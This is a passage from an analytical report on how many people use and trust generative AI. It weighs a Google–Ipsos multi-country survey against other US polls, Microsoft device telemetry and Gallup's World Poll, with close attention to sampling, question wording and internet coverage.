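DiSogra and colleagues found in 2011 that members of opt-in panels were more likely to be early adopters, which is more directly relevant to AI. They agreed more often with statements such as "I usually try new products before other people do". Ipsos has also found differences in how much time people spend online and how readily they express opinions there. It has developed weights to correct for all these differences when it combines opt-in and probability samples. The description of the Google survey mentions no such correction outside the United States.

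Early adopters are probably more likely than other people to have tried a chatbot, so this bias should raise reported AI use in the other 20 countries relative to the United States. The size of the bias is unknown because the studies are American, some are well over a decade old, and panels in Nigeria or India could be better or worse. It could easily be larger in a country where fewer people are online and paid surveys attract an especially keen minority.

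Comparing Canada with the United States provides a rough check, because the countries are similar in many ways but Ipsos sampled Canada from opt-in sources. Attitudes in the two samples were almost identical. In the United States, 33% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 34% in Canada, and 18% knew nothing about AI, compared with 16%. But 52% of Canadians had used generative AI, 12 points more than Americans. The gap may be real, but opt-in panels that overstated use without much affecting attitudes would produce a similar result. One pair of countries can't settle the matter, but if the bias were 12 points everywhere, Nigeria's 84% would become 72%, and the estimate for all Nigerian adults, 55% of whom are online, would be 40%.

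### Differences that coverage error can't explain

Coverage error is a problem where many people are offline, but it can't explain differences between countries where nearly everyone is online and Ipsos sampled in the same way. Those differences are large, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan 43 points apart on generative AI use, almost as far apart as Nigeria and the United States.

The Emirates' result also shows that a figure as high as Nigeria's is possible without a large offline population. So Nigeria's figure isn't necessarily due to the sampling, even though the sampling would have inflated it.

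This problem affects the other four developing countries less than Nigeria and India. Generative AI use among all adults would fall to the American level only if the share of adults online were as low as 54% in Brazil, 57% in South Africa, 61% in Mexico or 62% in Argentina. Internet use in all four is well above these levels, so counting all adults would shrink their leads over the United States but not eliminate them, unless panel members also use AI much more than other people online.

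### Do some respondents say yes to everything?

Survey results depend on how people answer as well as on who is sampled. Some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, a habit researchers call acquiescence. Others prefer the ends of a scale or stay near the middle. If such response styles are more common in some countries than in others, they can be mistaken for differences in behaviour or opinion. People who answer only for the reward and click yes without reading have the same effect.

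Ipsos asked how likely several outcomes were by 2050, including that AI destroys humanity and that it creates enough abundance for people to live off its benefits. These two outcomes are hard to reconcile. The table shows the shares of respondents who called each "very" or "extremely" likely.

| | Destruction of humanity | Abundance |
|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 52% |
| South Africa | 38% | 44% |
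| United Arab Emirates | 34% | 53% |
| Brazil | 28% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 23% | 58% |
| United States | 18% | 12% |
| Japan | 13% | 22% |

The Indian answers look like acquiescence but don't prove it, because 46% and 52% add up to 98%, so it could be that no one said both. The Nigerian answers look much less like acquiescence. Respondents there were more than twice as likely to expect abundance as destruction, and half of them called destruction unlikely.

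These answers also put a rough limit on how much habitual yes-saying could have raised the figures for AI use. Suppose some respondents say yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully. If only 40% of the truthful respondents in Nigeria used AI, 73% of the sample would have to be yes-sayers to produce the reported 84% (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.84). But yes-sayers would also have called the destruction of humanity very or extremely likely, and only 23% of Nigerian respondents did. Even if all of them were yes-sayers, use among the others would be 79%. In India, where 46% gave those answers, it would be 69%. The limit is not strict, because someone might say yes to a simple question by habit but choose a middle answer on a longer scale.

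Another test uses ratings. Ipsos asked respondents to rate eight possible benefits of AI from 1 to 10 for how promising they were, and eight possible harms for how concerning they were. People who give high numbers by habit should do so for both. Averaging the eight results in each group gives:

| | Benefits | Harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.8 | 7.7 | −1.9 |
| Japan | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
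| India | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.3 |
| Nigeria | 7.8 | 6.7 | +1.1 |
| Average of 21 countries | 6.7 | 7.1 | −0.4 |

Nigerian and Indian respondents rated the benefits higher than Americans did and the harms lower. A general preference for high numbers would have raised both ratings. The South African ratings fit that explanation better, averaging about 7.2 for both benefits and harms.

India's 16 average ratings all fall between 6.5 and 7.2, while the American ones range from 5.0 to 8.2. Some Indian respondents may have given similar answers to every item without thinking much. But Spain's averages are nearly as close together, so this is weak evidence of a problem specific to India.

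The evidence is clearer that Nigerian and Japanese respondents differ in how often they choose extreme answers. Between 19% and 33% of Nigerian respondents gave the harms a 10, depending on the item, and between 8% and 13% gave them a 1. In Japan, no more than 13% gave any one harm a 10, and up to 29% chose 5. Comparing only the strongest answer on a scale, such as trusting AI "a great deal", will therefore exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Combining the top two answers reduces this distortion.

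Acquiescence matters least when respondents choose between two opposing statements, because they can't simply agree. Asked whether technology companies were introducing AI responsibly or irresponsibly, 77% of Nigerians and 64% of Indians surveyed chose "responsibly", compared with 36% of Americans. The published questionnaire lists the unfavourable statement first, so a habit of picking the first option would have lowered these percentages.

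## How many Americans use AI?

The gap between Nigeria and the United States also depends on the American figure, and 40% is probably too low. Other US surveys suggest that 45% to 50% of American adults were deliberately using generative AI in late 2025. Surveys with broader questions, which can also count people who only come across AI in search results or other software, give 54% to 62%.

The 40% is hardest to reconcile with another poll by Ipsos itself. In March 2026, Ipsos polled KnowledgePanel, the source of the Google survey's US sample, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The poll found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Anyone who has used AI in the past week has also used it in the past year, so the past-week figure should be the lower of the two.

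### Other American surveys

Several other organisations have asked Americans similar questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covers chatbots, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers AI of any kind. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly figures for people aged 18 to 64. Epoch AI also ran an earlier poll with the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which weighted the results to represent registered voters (*Polling on AI usage*, 2025).

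| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What respondents said they used | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Ipsos, question 4 | September–October 2025 | About 1,000 adults | "generative AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude", or AI to make images, video or audio | Past 12 months | 40% |
| Google–Ipsos, question 3 | September–October 2025 | The same adults | "an AI tool or application" | Past 12 months | 54% |
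| NORC | November 2025 | 1,090 adults | "AI for personal activities in your everyday life" | None given | 62% |
| Bick and colleagues | October–December 2025 | Ages 18–64 | "Generative AI", at work or outside it | None given | 56% |
| Epoch AI and Blue Rose | November–December 2025 | 5,660 adults | Named AI services | Past week | About 57% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" | "Ever" | 49% |
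| Ipsos and Epoch AI | March 2026 | 2,021 adults | Any of a list of named AI services | Past week | 50% |

The NORC figure includes everyone except the 38% who said they never use AI, down from 51% in April 2025 and 42% in August.

The results depend on the question's wording at least as much as on the survey's date. More people say yes to questions about "AI" in general than to questions about generative AI or chatbots. Brookings, a US think tank, cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56% of adults used "AI tools", close to the 54% on Google's broader question. Pew asked the same people both kinds of question. About 66% said they interact with AI at least several times a week, but only 34% use a chatbot that often.

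### Why is the past-week figure higher?

The results of the two KnowledgePanel polls are 10 points apart, too large a gap to be due to chance. The polls' margins of error, 3.2 and 2.2 points, combine to 3.9 points (√(3.2² + 2.2²)).

The real discrepancy is probably larger than 10 points, because some people who used AI during the year won't have used it in any given week. In Pew's survey, the 34% who use chatbots at least several times a week make up about 70% of chatbot users. If the Google–Ipsos respondents were similar, between 28% and 40% of Americans had used generative AI in the week before that survey, which would make the discrepancy 10 to 22 points.

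AI use rose in the five months between the polls, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between them. The figure from Bick and colleagues went from 54.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 55.9% in the fourth and 57.9% in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2 to 3 points over five months. Longer comparisons suggest slightly faster growth, of 4 or 5 points over five months. The Google–Ipsos figure for the United States rose 11 points in a year, and Pew's figure for ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% between early 2025 and early 2026, although Pew changed its wording.

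In the Google–Ipsos survey, 7% of Americans were not sure whether they had used generative AI. The March poll had no "not sure" option, so unsure respondents had to tick a service, say they had used none or skip the question, which only 1% did. If everyone who was unsure in the Google–Ipsos survey had used generative AI, the share of Americans who had used it would rise from 40% to 47%. If they had used it at the same rate as everyone else, the share would rise to 43% (40 ÷ 0.93).

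Google asked one yes-or-no question that named three chatbots as examples. Epoch AI had respondents tick each service they had used from a list, which gives people more reminders. The list included Microsoft Copilot (used by 11%) and Meta AI (8%), which Google's question didn't mention. In Epoch AI's survey, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT, and another 19% had used only other services on the list.

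The best evidence on the size of the list's effect comes from Blue Rose. In late 2025, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women said they had used at least one listed service in the past week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). When Blue Rose asked more generally how often people used AI tools, only 38.9% said once or twice a week or more. Both results represent registered voters, and they are about 18 points apart. Some of that gap is not due to the list, since an occasional user may happen to have used AI in the past week, so 18 points is better read as a maximum.

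Respondents may also tick services on a list carelessly. To detect this, Epoch AI and Ipsos included an invented service called Clarity AI (Epoch AI, 2026). Fewer than 0.5% of respondents said they had used it, so careless ticking probably raised reported use by a few percentage points at most.

**AI built into other products.** Google shows AI-written summaries above many search results, and people differ on whether reading one counts as using AI. Among people who ticked Gemini in the March poll, 39% had typed a question into a Gemini chat and 47% had seen a summary in Google Search (Ipsos, 2026, topline). Since 21% of all adults ticked Gemini, about 10% of adults ticked it and had seen a summary. Some of them had also used Gemini in other ways, or had used ChatGPT, so removing people who had only read summaries would lower the 50% by less than 10 points.

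In the same poll, only 75% of people who had used AI in the past week said they had ever typed a question or prompt to an AI service. That is about 38% of all adults, close to Google's 40%.

Many more people could be counted as either users or non-users. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read AI search summaries and another 10% weren't sure whether they did, while 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. AI features in phones probably cause similar confusion, but we can't estimate how much from these polls.

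The effects overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For example, someone who was "not sure" in the autumn could easily have ticked Gemini in March because of a search summary. Together, the effects are large enough to explain a 10-point difference between the polls, and quite possibly a 20-point one, even if both polls were sound.

### A range for late 2025

Pew's 49% is the easiest figure to compare with Google's 40%, because both questions name a few chatbots as examples. Subtracting 2 to 4 points for growth since the autumn gives 45% to 47%. The Google–Ipsos result would be close to that range if most of the people who were unsure had used generative AI.

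The figures from Bick and colleagues need a different adjustment because they leave out people over 64, who use AI much less. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on its February survey, found that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and older never use chatbots. People of that age are about 22% of American adults. If a quarter of them use generative AI, the estimate for all adults in the last quarter of 2025 is

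0.78 × 56% + 0.22 × 25% ≈ 49%.

The third-quarter figure is 48%. Both surveys asked what people use now, so they may miss people who tried a chatbot earlier and stopped. A past-year figure should be a little higher.

There is also some evidence against a much higher estimate. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in June 2025 just over half of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The share who had used it themselves must have been lower, unless respondents overlooked some kinds of AI.

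A range of 45% to 50% therefore seems reasonable for deliberate use of generative AI in late 2025. The survey's 40% is lower, but not by enough to suggest a serious fault in the US sample.

### Has use grown in 2026?

The latest figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the data from Bick and colleagues. In August 2026, 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 61.8% in the second quarter. Growth may have slowed, though a one-point change could be noise. With the same adjustment for older people, the August figure is about 53% of all adults, or slightly more if use among the over-64s has risen since February.

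Past-week figures are higher. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the week before a poll in May. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) gives the same 65% for May, up from 52% in February. Both May figures may come from the same poll, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

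A 13-point rise in three months is hard to believe as a measure of new users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows past-week use rising by only about 3 points between the first and second quarters, from 44.6% to 47.9%. In Edison's figures for individual products, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Gemini use rose from 25% to 38% while ChatGPT use rose from 36% to 43%. Some of the extra Gemini users may be people who had begun to notice, or to count, the AI in Google's other products, which would help explain the size of the rise.

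The clearest change in 2026 is how often people use AI. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that the share using it at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, in polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos. Later waves aren't exactly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest answer option from October is "5 or more days", and the poll now asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". The poll also tells respondents at the start that "AI service" means consumer products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

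### What this does to the gap with Nigeria

If 45% to 50% of Americans were using generative AI in late 2025, the gap with the 84% of Nigerian respondents is 34 to 39 points instead of 44. But the estimate for all Nigerian adults, including those offline, was 46% to 51%. That is almost the same as the American range, so it is unclear which country had the higher rate.

This comparison adjusts the American figure for question wording but not the Nigerian one, so it may understate Nigerian use. Nigerians, like Americans, may forget products or overlook AI built into other apps. Meta, for example, has put its chatbot into WhatsApp, and Epoch AI notes that Meta is strongest outside the United States, where WhatsApp dominates.

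The correction for Nigeria is probably smaller, because far fewer respondents there said no or were unsure whether they had used AI. Raising the American figure from 40% to between 45% and 50% means reclassifying 8% to 17% of the people who had not said yes. Reclassifying the same share in Nigeria would raise its figure from 84% to between 85% and 87%. If 55% of Nigerian adults are online, the estimate for all adults would rise only from 46% to 47% or 48%.

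Even if every Nigerian respondent had used generative AI, the estimate for all Nigerian adults would be 55%, 5 to 10 points above the American range. A large Nigerian lead among all adults would require many more Nigerians to be online than most of the estimates suggest.

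## Do other measures of use rank countries the same way?

Other measures broadly agree with the survey about rich countries but not about developing ones. Microsoft estimates AI use from records of what people do on their devices. It ranks all six developing countries in the Google–Ipsos survey below the United States, with Nigeria last of the 21 countries.

These figures also have serious faults. They depend on assumptions about phones, which Microsoft mostly can't observe, and the Nigerian figure appears to be an average for West Africa. Even so, they make it less likely that Indians in general use AI more than Americans do, though the question remains open for Nigerians.

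### How Microsoft turns device data into a share of people

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines AI use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft doesn't ask anybody a question. It starts from telemetry, the data that software sends back to its maker. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains the method:

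1. Microsoft logs whether users visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It can observe this mainly on Windows desktops and tablets. A single visit counts as use.
2. It leaves out users with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity a month. The 90 minutes cover everything they do, not just AI.
3. It scales the result up to all devices, allowing for how many users share data with Microsoft, how common desktops and tablets are in the country, and how much internet use happens on phones.
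4. It adjusts for internet access and population, which makes the result a share of all working-age people, including those offline.
5. Where it has too little data about a country, it uses a regional average.

Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on whether people remember using ChatGPT, whether they say yes out of habit, or who joins a panel. But the third step requires Microsoft to estimate the behaviour of people it has never observed, who make up most users in a country where most people go online only by phone.

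This invented example is much simpler than Microsoft's model. In two countries, half of the people with a Windows computer visit an AI tool, but the countries differ in how many people have only a phone.

| Invented example, per 100 working-age people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Have a Windows computer | 60 | 10 |
| Online by phone only | 30 | 50 |
| Offline | 10 | 40 |
| Computer users who visit an AI tool | 30 | 5 |
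| Estimate if phone-only people are as likely to use AI | 45% | 30% |
| Estimate if they are half as likely | 37.5% | 17.5% |

Changing the assumption about phones lowers the estimate by a sixth in Country A and by more than two-fifths in Country B. Microsoft cannot tell which assumption is right from what it observes on computers.

Scaling up from computer owners could overstate or understate AI use. People who own a computer tend to be richer and better educated than people with only a phone, so they probably use AI more. But some AI use happens almost entirely on phones. Meta's chatbot, for example, is inside WhatsApp, and someone who talks to it there may never visit an AI website on a computer.

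Shared computers cause a similar problem. If five people share a computer and only one of them uses ChatGPT, a method that counts each computer as one person will show 100% of them using AI instead of 20%. If all five use it, the method will count one user instead of five. Microsoft's data also leave out Macs and Chromebooks. Microsoft corrects for the market share of other operating systems, but it still has to assume that their owners use AI about as much as Windows users do.

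The choice of tools matters too. The 19 include Russian, Korean and Chinese services as well as American ones, but not Doubao, one of the most widely used chatbots in China. Our World in Data notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

American surveys provide a check on the level of Microsoft's estimates. Microsoft's figure for the United States was 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, while Bick and colleagues found 57.9% for almost the same age group in that quarter. The survey figure may be somewhat too high, since some respondents probably count AI summaries in search results. Microsoft may also be counting use over a shorter period. A chart in its report labels the figures for Japan and the world a "3-month average", which suggests monthly counts that would often miss people who use AI only every few months.

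Still, a gap of 27 points is too large to ignore. Microsoft's percentages probably understate how many people use AI at all. They are more useful for comparing countries, as long as the undercount is about the same in each.

### Where the two rankings agree and disagree

Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States is 21st. The table shows the six developing countries in the Google–Ipsos survey, with the Emirates and the United States for comparison.

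| Country | Google–Ipsos, question 4 | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | Change in points | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 85% | 59.4% | 70.1% | 10.7 | 18% |
| United States | 40% | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| South Africa | 70% | 19.3% | 23.1% | 3.8 | 20% |
| Argentina | 65% | 17.8% | 21.9% | 4.1 | 23% |
| Mexico | 66% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 3.4 | 20% |
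| Brazil | 74% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 3.5 | 22% |
| India | 83% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.4 | 24% |
| Nigeria | 84% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 1.4 | 16% |

The six developing countries average 19% on Microsoft's measure, against 41% for the 15 high-income countries in the survey. In the survey itself, the developing countries averaged 74% and the high-income countries 58%. South Africa is the only developing country ahead of any high-income one on Microsoft's measure, leading Japan by less than a point.

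A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the survey's ranking and Microsoft's is about −0.2 for all 21 countries but about 0.5 for the 15 high-income ones. Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, when Ipsos did its fieldwork, give nearly the same results.

The two measures rank rich countries in broadly similar ways. Both put the Emirates and Singapore first and Japan at or near the bottom. They differ most on France, which is 18th of 21 in the survey and fourth in Microsoft's figures. The United States is last in the survey and 11th in Microsoft's figures, between South Korea and Germany. Its last place in the survey may therefore be partly due to how Ipsos recruited respondents in other countries.

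Microsoft's figures are much further below the survey's in developing countries than in high-income ones. In the high-income countries, Microsoft's figure ranges from half of the survey's (Poland) to 94% of it (France). In the six developing countries, it ranges from 12% (Nigeria) to 34% (Argentina). The two ranges don't overlap, so random error is not a plausible explanation. At least one of the methods must work differently in developing countries.

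### Nigeria's figure is probably not Nigerian

Microsoft puts the rate of AI use in Nigeria at 8.7% for the first half of 2025, 9.3% for the second half and 10.1% for the first quarter of 2026. It gives the same three figures for 11 other countries: Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Sierra Leone and Togo. These countries differ widely in income and internet access, so it is very unlikely that all 12 had the same rate in all three periods. The 10.1% is almost certainly the regional average that Microsoft uses when it lacks data.

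It isn't clear how Microsoft calculates this average. The separate estimates for Senegal (13.9%), Côte d'Ivoire (13.1%) and the Gambia (11.4%) are all higher than 10.1%.

Microsoft's 10.1% is a regional average, which is weak evidence about a country as large as Nigeria. If 10.1% of Nigeria's roughly 115 million adults used AI, there would be about 12 million users, compared with about 97 million if the survey's 84% held for all adults. The true number is very probably between these, but Microsoft's figure doesn't narrow the range much.

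India, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Argentina don't have this problem. Each has a set of figures that no other country shares.

### Rates, numbers of users and growth

Microsoft also compares the Global North, meaning wealthy industrialised countries, with the Global South, which covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the North and 15.4% in the South used generative AI. The comparison is quite different for the number of users.

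The world figure of 17.8% is an average of the two groups weighted by population, which makes it possible to work out how large they are. If *w* is the North's share of working-age people, then

27.5*w* + 15.4(1 − *w*) = 17.8,

which gives a *w* of about 0.2. The South's share of all users is then

0.8 × 15.4 ÷ 17.8 ≈ 69%.

About seven in ten users of generative AI live in the Global South, even on a measure that may undercount users there. India has roughly a billion people aged 15 to 64 and the United States about 220 million, so Microsoft's rates would mean about 175 million users in India and 70 million in the United States. A company looking for customers could reasonably rank India ahead of the United States by number of users, while an economist studying adoption could reasonably rank it behind by the share of people who use AI.

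The gap in growth between North and South also depends on how growth is measured. Microsoft writes that adoption is growing "more than twice as fast" in the North, which is true in percentage points. Over the second half of 2025, use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 points in the South. But the South started from a lower level, so the difference in relative growth is much smaller, at 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

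Since the first half of 2025, India's rate has grown by 24% and the American rate by 19%, so India is catching up in relative terms, but the gap between them has widened from 12.1 to 13.7 percentage points. The contrast is greater in Cambodia, where the rate grew by 25%, among the 15 fastest increases on Microsoft's list, but only from 4.6% to 5.7%, the lowest rate of any country in the report.

AI use is growing fast in some rich countries too. South Korea leads the list with 43%, and Japan is third with 34%. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to AI models getting better at Asian languages.

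A later edition came out on 21 September 2026. It covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the American rate at 33.0% in the second quarter, still in 21st place. It gives 70.1% for the Emirates, but that is the previous quarter's figure. The new figure is 73.3%, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. RYT9 also gives rates of 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South. The gap widened again, from 12.1 to 12.6 points, although relative growth was about 5% in both.

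### Does internet access explain the disagreement?

Internet access explains part of the difference. Microsoft's estimates cover people who are offline, whom Ipsos could not reach outside the United States. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. None of the countries in the Google–Ipsos survey is low-income, but India and Nigeria have large offline populations.

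Microsoft gives internet access as 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the rates of AI use by these shares gives a rough rate among people who are online:

27.5 ÷ 0.901 ≈ 31% in the North

15.4 ÷ 0.657 ≈ 23% in the South

The gap falls from 12 points to 7, so internet access accounts for about two-fifths of it. The rest could reflect differences in digital skills (which Microsoft also mentions), languages or prices, or errors in the scaling for phones.

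The same calculation removes more than half of India's gap with the United States. With 60% of Indians online, Microsoft's figure for India rises from 17.6% to 29%. The American figure rises to 35% if about 90% of Americans are online. Indian internet users would then be slightly less likely than American ones to use AI, whereas in the Google–Ipsos survey they were nearly twice as likely (83% against about 44%).

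So coverage error can't be the whole explanation. Brazil and Argentina are further evidence, because most people in both countries are online, yet Microsoft's figure is only about a quarter of the survey's for Brazil and a third for Argentina.

Occasional use can't account for much of the disagreement, unless respondents used the words "a lot" very loosely. Developing countries may have many occasional users, and the survey would count more of them than Microsoft does because it included anyone who had used generative AI at least once in twelve months, while Microsoft covers a shorter period. But 44% of Indian respondents said they used AI "a lot". Even if nobody offline uses AI, that would be about 26% of all Indians, well above the 15.7% whom Microsoft counted as users of any kind in the second half of 2025.

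Another possible explanation is that people who take online surveys use AI more than other people online. The survey of AI features reported by the Free Press Journal supports this. It found that 44% of Indian internet users used these features, which would be about 27% of the population, compared with about 50% from the Google–Ipsos survey.

Microsoft may also miss more users in countries where people rely on phones. In the United States, the survey figure was 1.85 times Microsoft's. If Microsoft missed the same share of users in India as it seems to in the United States, the Indian rate for early 2026 would be about 33% (17.6% × 1.85) instead of Microsoft's 17.6%. It could well miss a larger share in India, because more people there go online only by phone.

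The survey panel probably over-represents keen users, and the other measure probably misses some people who use AI on their phones. Together, these two errors could explain the whole disagreement. A usage rate in India between 27% and 50% would fit the evidence, and most of that range is below the 45% to 50% estimated for Americans.

### Gallup's World Poll

A survey that reaches people offline could settle much of this. Gallup, a US polling company, partnered with Microsoft to include questions about AI in its 2026 World Poll. Gallup normally selects people at random and interviews them by telephone or in person, so respondents don't need to be online, though the method can vary by country.

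The poll will eventually cover more than 140 countries. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reported the first results, from 37 countries, in September. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The results published so far don't include India. Begeek gives a result for Kenya but none for Nigeria.

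Gallup seems to have put more work into its question than Google did. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused people, so the final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

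Most interviewees took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". This may be why the two Google–Ipsos questions gave similar results in most countries, even though one was supposed to be much broader.

Gallup asks people about using AI only if they have heard of it. In the median country, 81% had. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 43% used AI daily, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Singapore had the highest daily use, at 46%, so a median of 43% would require half of the countries to fall between 43% and 46%. ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) reports that 57% had never used AI, which leaves 43% who had used it at least once.

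That 43% is well below the Google–Ipsos average of 62%, even though Gallup polled people roughly half a year later and counted those who had last used AI more than a year earlier. The surveys cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a lower figure from a poll that includes people who are offline or have never heard of AI.

Gallup told Gault that an employed person counts as a daily user if they use AI every day for either work or personal reasons. Anyone without a job counts if they use it every day. The questionnaire also separates people who use AI once a day from those who use it several times, because the test interviews showed that the two groups use it very differently.

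The few published country figures allow a comparison with Microsoft's:

| Country | Gallup, daily use, April–July 2026 | Microsoft, any use, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 46% | 63.4% |
| China | 35% | 16.4% |
| Canada | 29% | 37.3% |

The figures for Singapore and Canada are compatible, since daily users should be fewer than all users. The figures for China conflict, because Gallup found twice as many daily users there as Microsoft found users of any kind, and the few months between the two measurements can't explain the difference. Microsoft's figure is probably the wrong one, since its coverage of China is known to be poor.

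A larger share of respondents were daily users in China, a middle-income country, than in Canada, a rich one, and an online panel is not the obvious cause. That makes a high rate in India or Brazil more believable, but it is not direct evidence about either. Chinese people mostly use Chinese chatbots, several of which Microsoft doesn't track, while it does track ChatGPT and Gemini.

### The United States, Nigeria and India by source

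The table brings together the figures for the three countries. The adjusted rows are estimates, calculated from the shares of people online.

| Source | Whom it covers | US | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Ipsos, question 4, autumn 2025 | Adults, but only those online in Nigeria and India | 40% | 84% | 83% |
| The same, adjusted for people offline | All adults | 40% | 46–51% | About 50% |
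| Other US surveys, late 2025 | All adults | 45–50% | | |
| Indian survey of AI features, adjusted for people offline | Whole population | | | About 27% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Ages 15–64 | 28.3% | 9.3% (regional) | 15.7% |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | Ages 15–64 | 31.3% | 10.1% (regional) | 17.6% |
| The same, adjusted to people online | Ages 15–64, online | 35% | 18% (regional) | 29% |

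Including people who are offline changes the comparison most. Combined with the higher American figures from other surveys, it puts the United States close to a tie with India and Nigeria. The United States is clearly ahead only in Microsoft's figures, which don't rely on online panels but do rely on guesses about phones. The separate survey of AI features also gives a much lower rate for India than for the United States, so the United States probably ranks above India. Nigeria has no comparable second source, and Microsoft's regional average is too weak as evidence to show which of the two countries ranks higher.

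## Do people in developing countries trust AI more?

In the Google–Ipsos survey, respondents in all six developing countries gave more favourable answers about AI than Americans did on every measure of trust, confidence and excitement. In all but Argentina, answers were also more favourable than in any of the eight European countries.

Polls with random samples agree that Americans are unusually worried about AI and that Nigerians and Indians are less worried, but they don't find large enthusiastic majorities in developing countries. In Brazil, they find that most people are mainly concerned, while the Google–Ipsos survey found that a clear majority were mainly excited.

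### What Ipsos asked about trust

Ipsos asked about four things that could each be called "trust in AI". One was how much respondents trust an AI tool "to give you accurate information". They could answer a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all.

Ipsos also asked people how much they would trust AI to handle personal tasks for them, and then professional tasks, with the same four answers to choose from. It gave no examples of these tasks, so one respondent may have pictured a shopping list and another a bank transfer.

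The confidence questions were about institutions, not AI itself. Respondents rated their confidence that technology companies and their own government would "oversee the development of AI in the best interest of the public". The five possible answers ranged from "total confidence" to "no confidence at all", with "some confidence" in the middle.

Respondents said whether AI made them excited, mostly excited but somewhat concerned, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned. The survey offered no neutral answer.

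The table shows the shares of respondents who trust AI a great deal or a fair amount, who have at least some confidence, and who chose one of the two answers on the excited side. The last two columns are plain averages of country results.

| | US | France | Argentina | South Korea | India | Nigeria | Six developing countries | 15 high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's accuracy | 41% | 34% | 56% | 79% | 86% | 94% | 77% | 55% |
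| Trust AI with personal tasks | 25% | 29% | 39% | 73% | 81% | 89% | 68% | 43% |
| Trust AI with professional tasks | 26% | 29% | 41% | 72% | 81% | 92% | 71% | 44% |
| Confidence in technology companies | 48% | 54% | 75% | 87% | 90% | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Confidence in the national government | 31% | 29% | 51% | 73% | 86% | 68% | 65% | 54% |
| More excited than concerned | 33% | 43% | 58% | 65% | 69% | 80% | 67% | 49% |

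Americans were much more likely to trust AI to be accurate than to trust it to do personal tasks for them, with a gap of 16 points. The gap was 17 points in Argentina but only 5 in Nigeria, India and France, though in France trust in AI's accuracy was already low.

The contrast looks even greater when only the strongest answer is counted. In Nigeria 49% trusted AI's accuracy "a great deal", compared with 12% in South Korea and 3% in the United States. Some of that contrast may come from differences in how people use the answer scale. South Koreans mostly answered "a fair amount", and when the two answers are combined, they are close to Indians.

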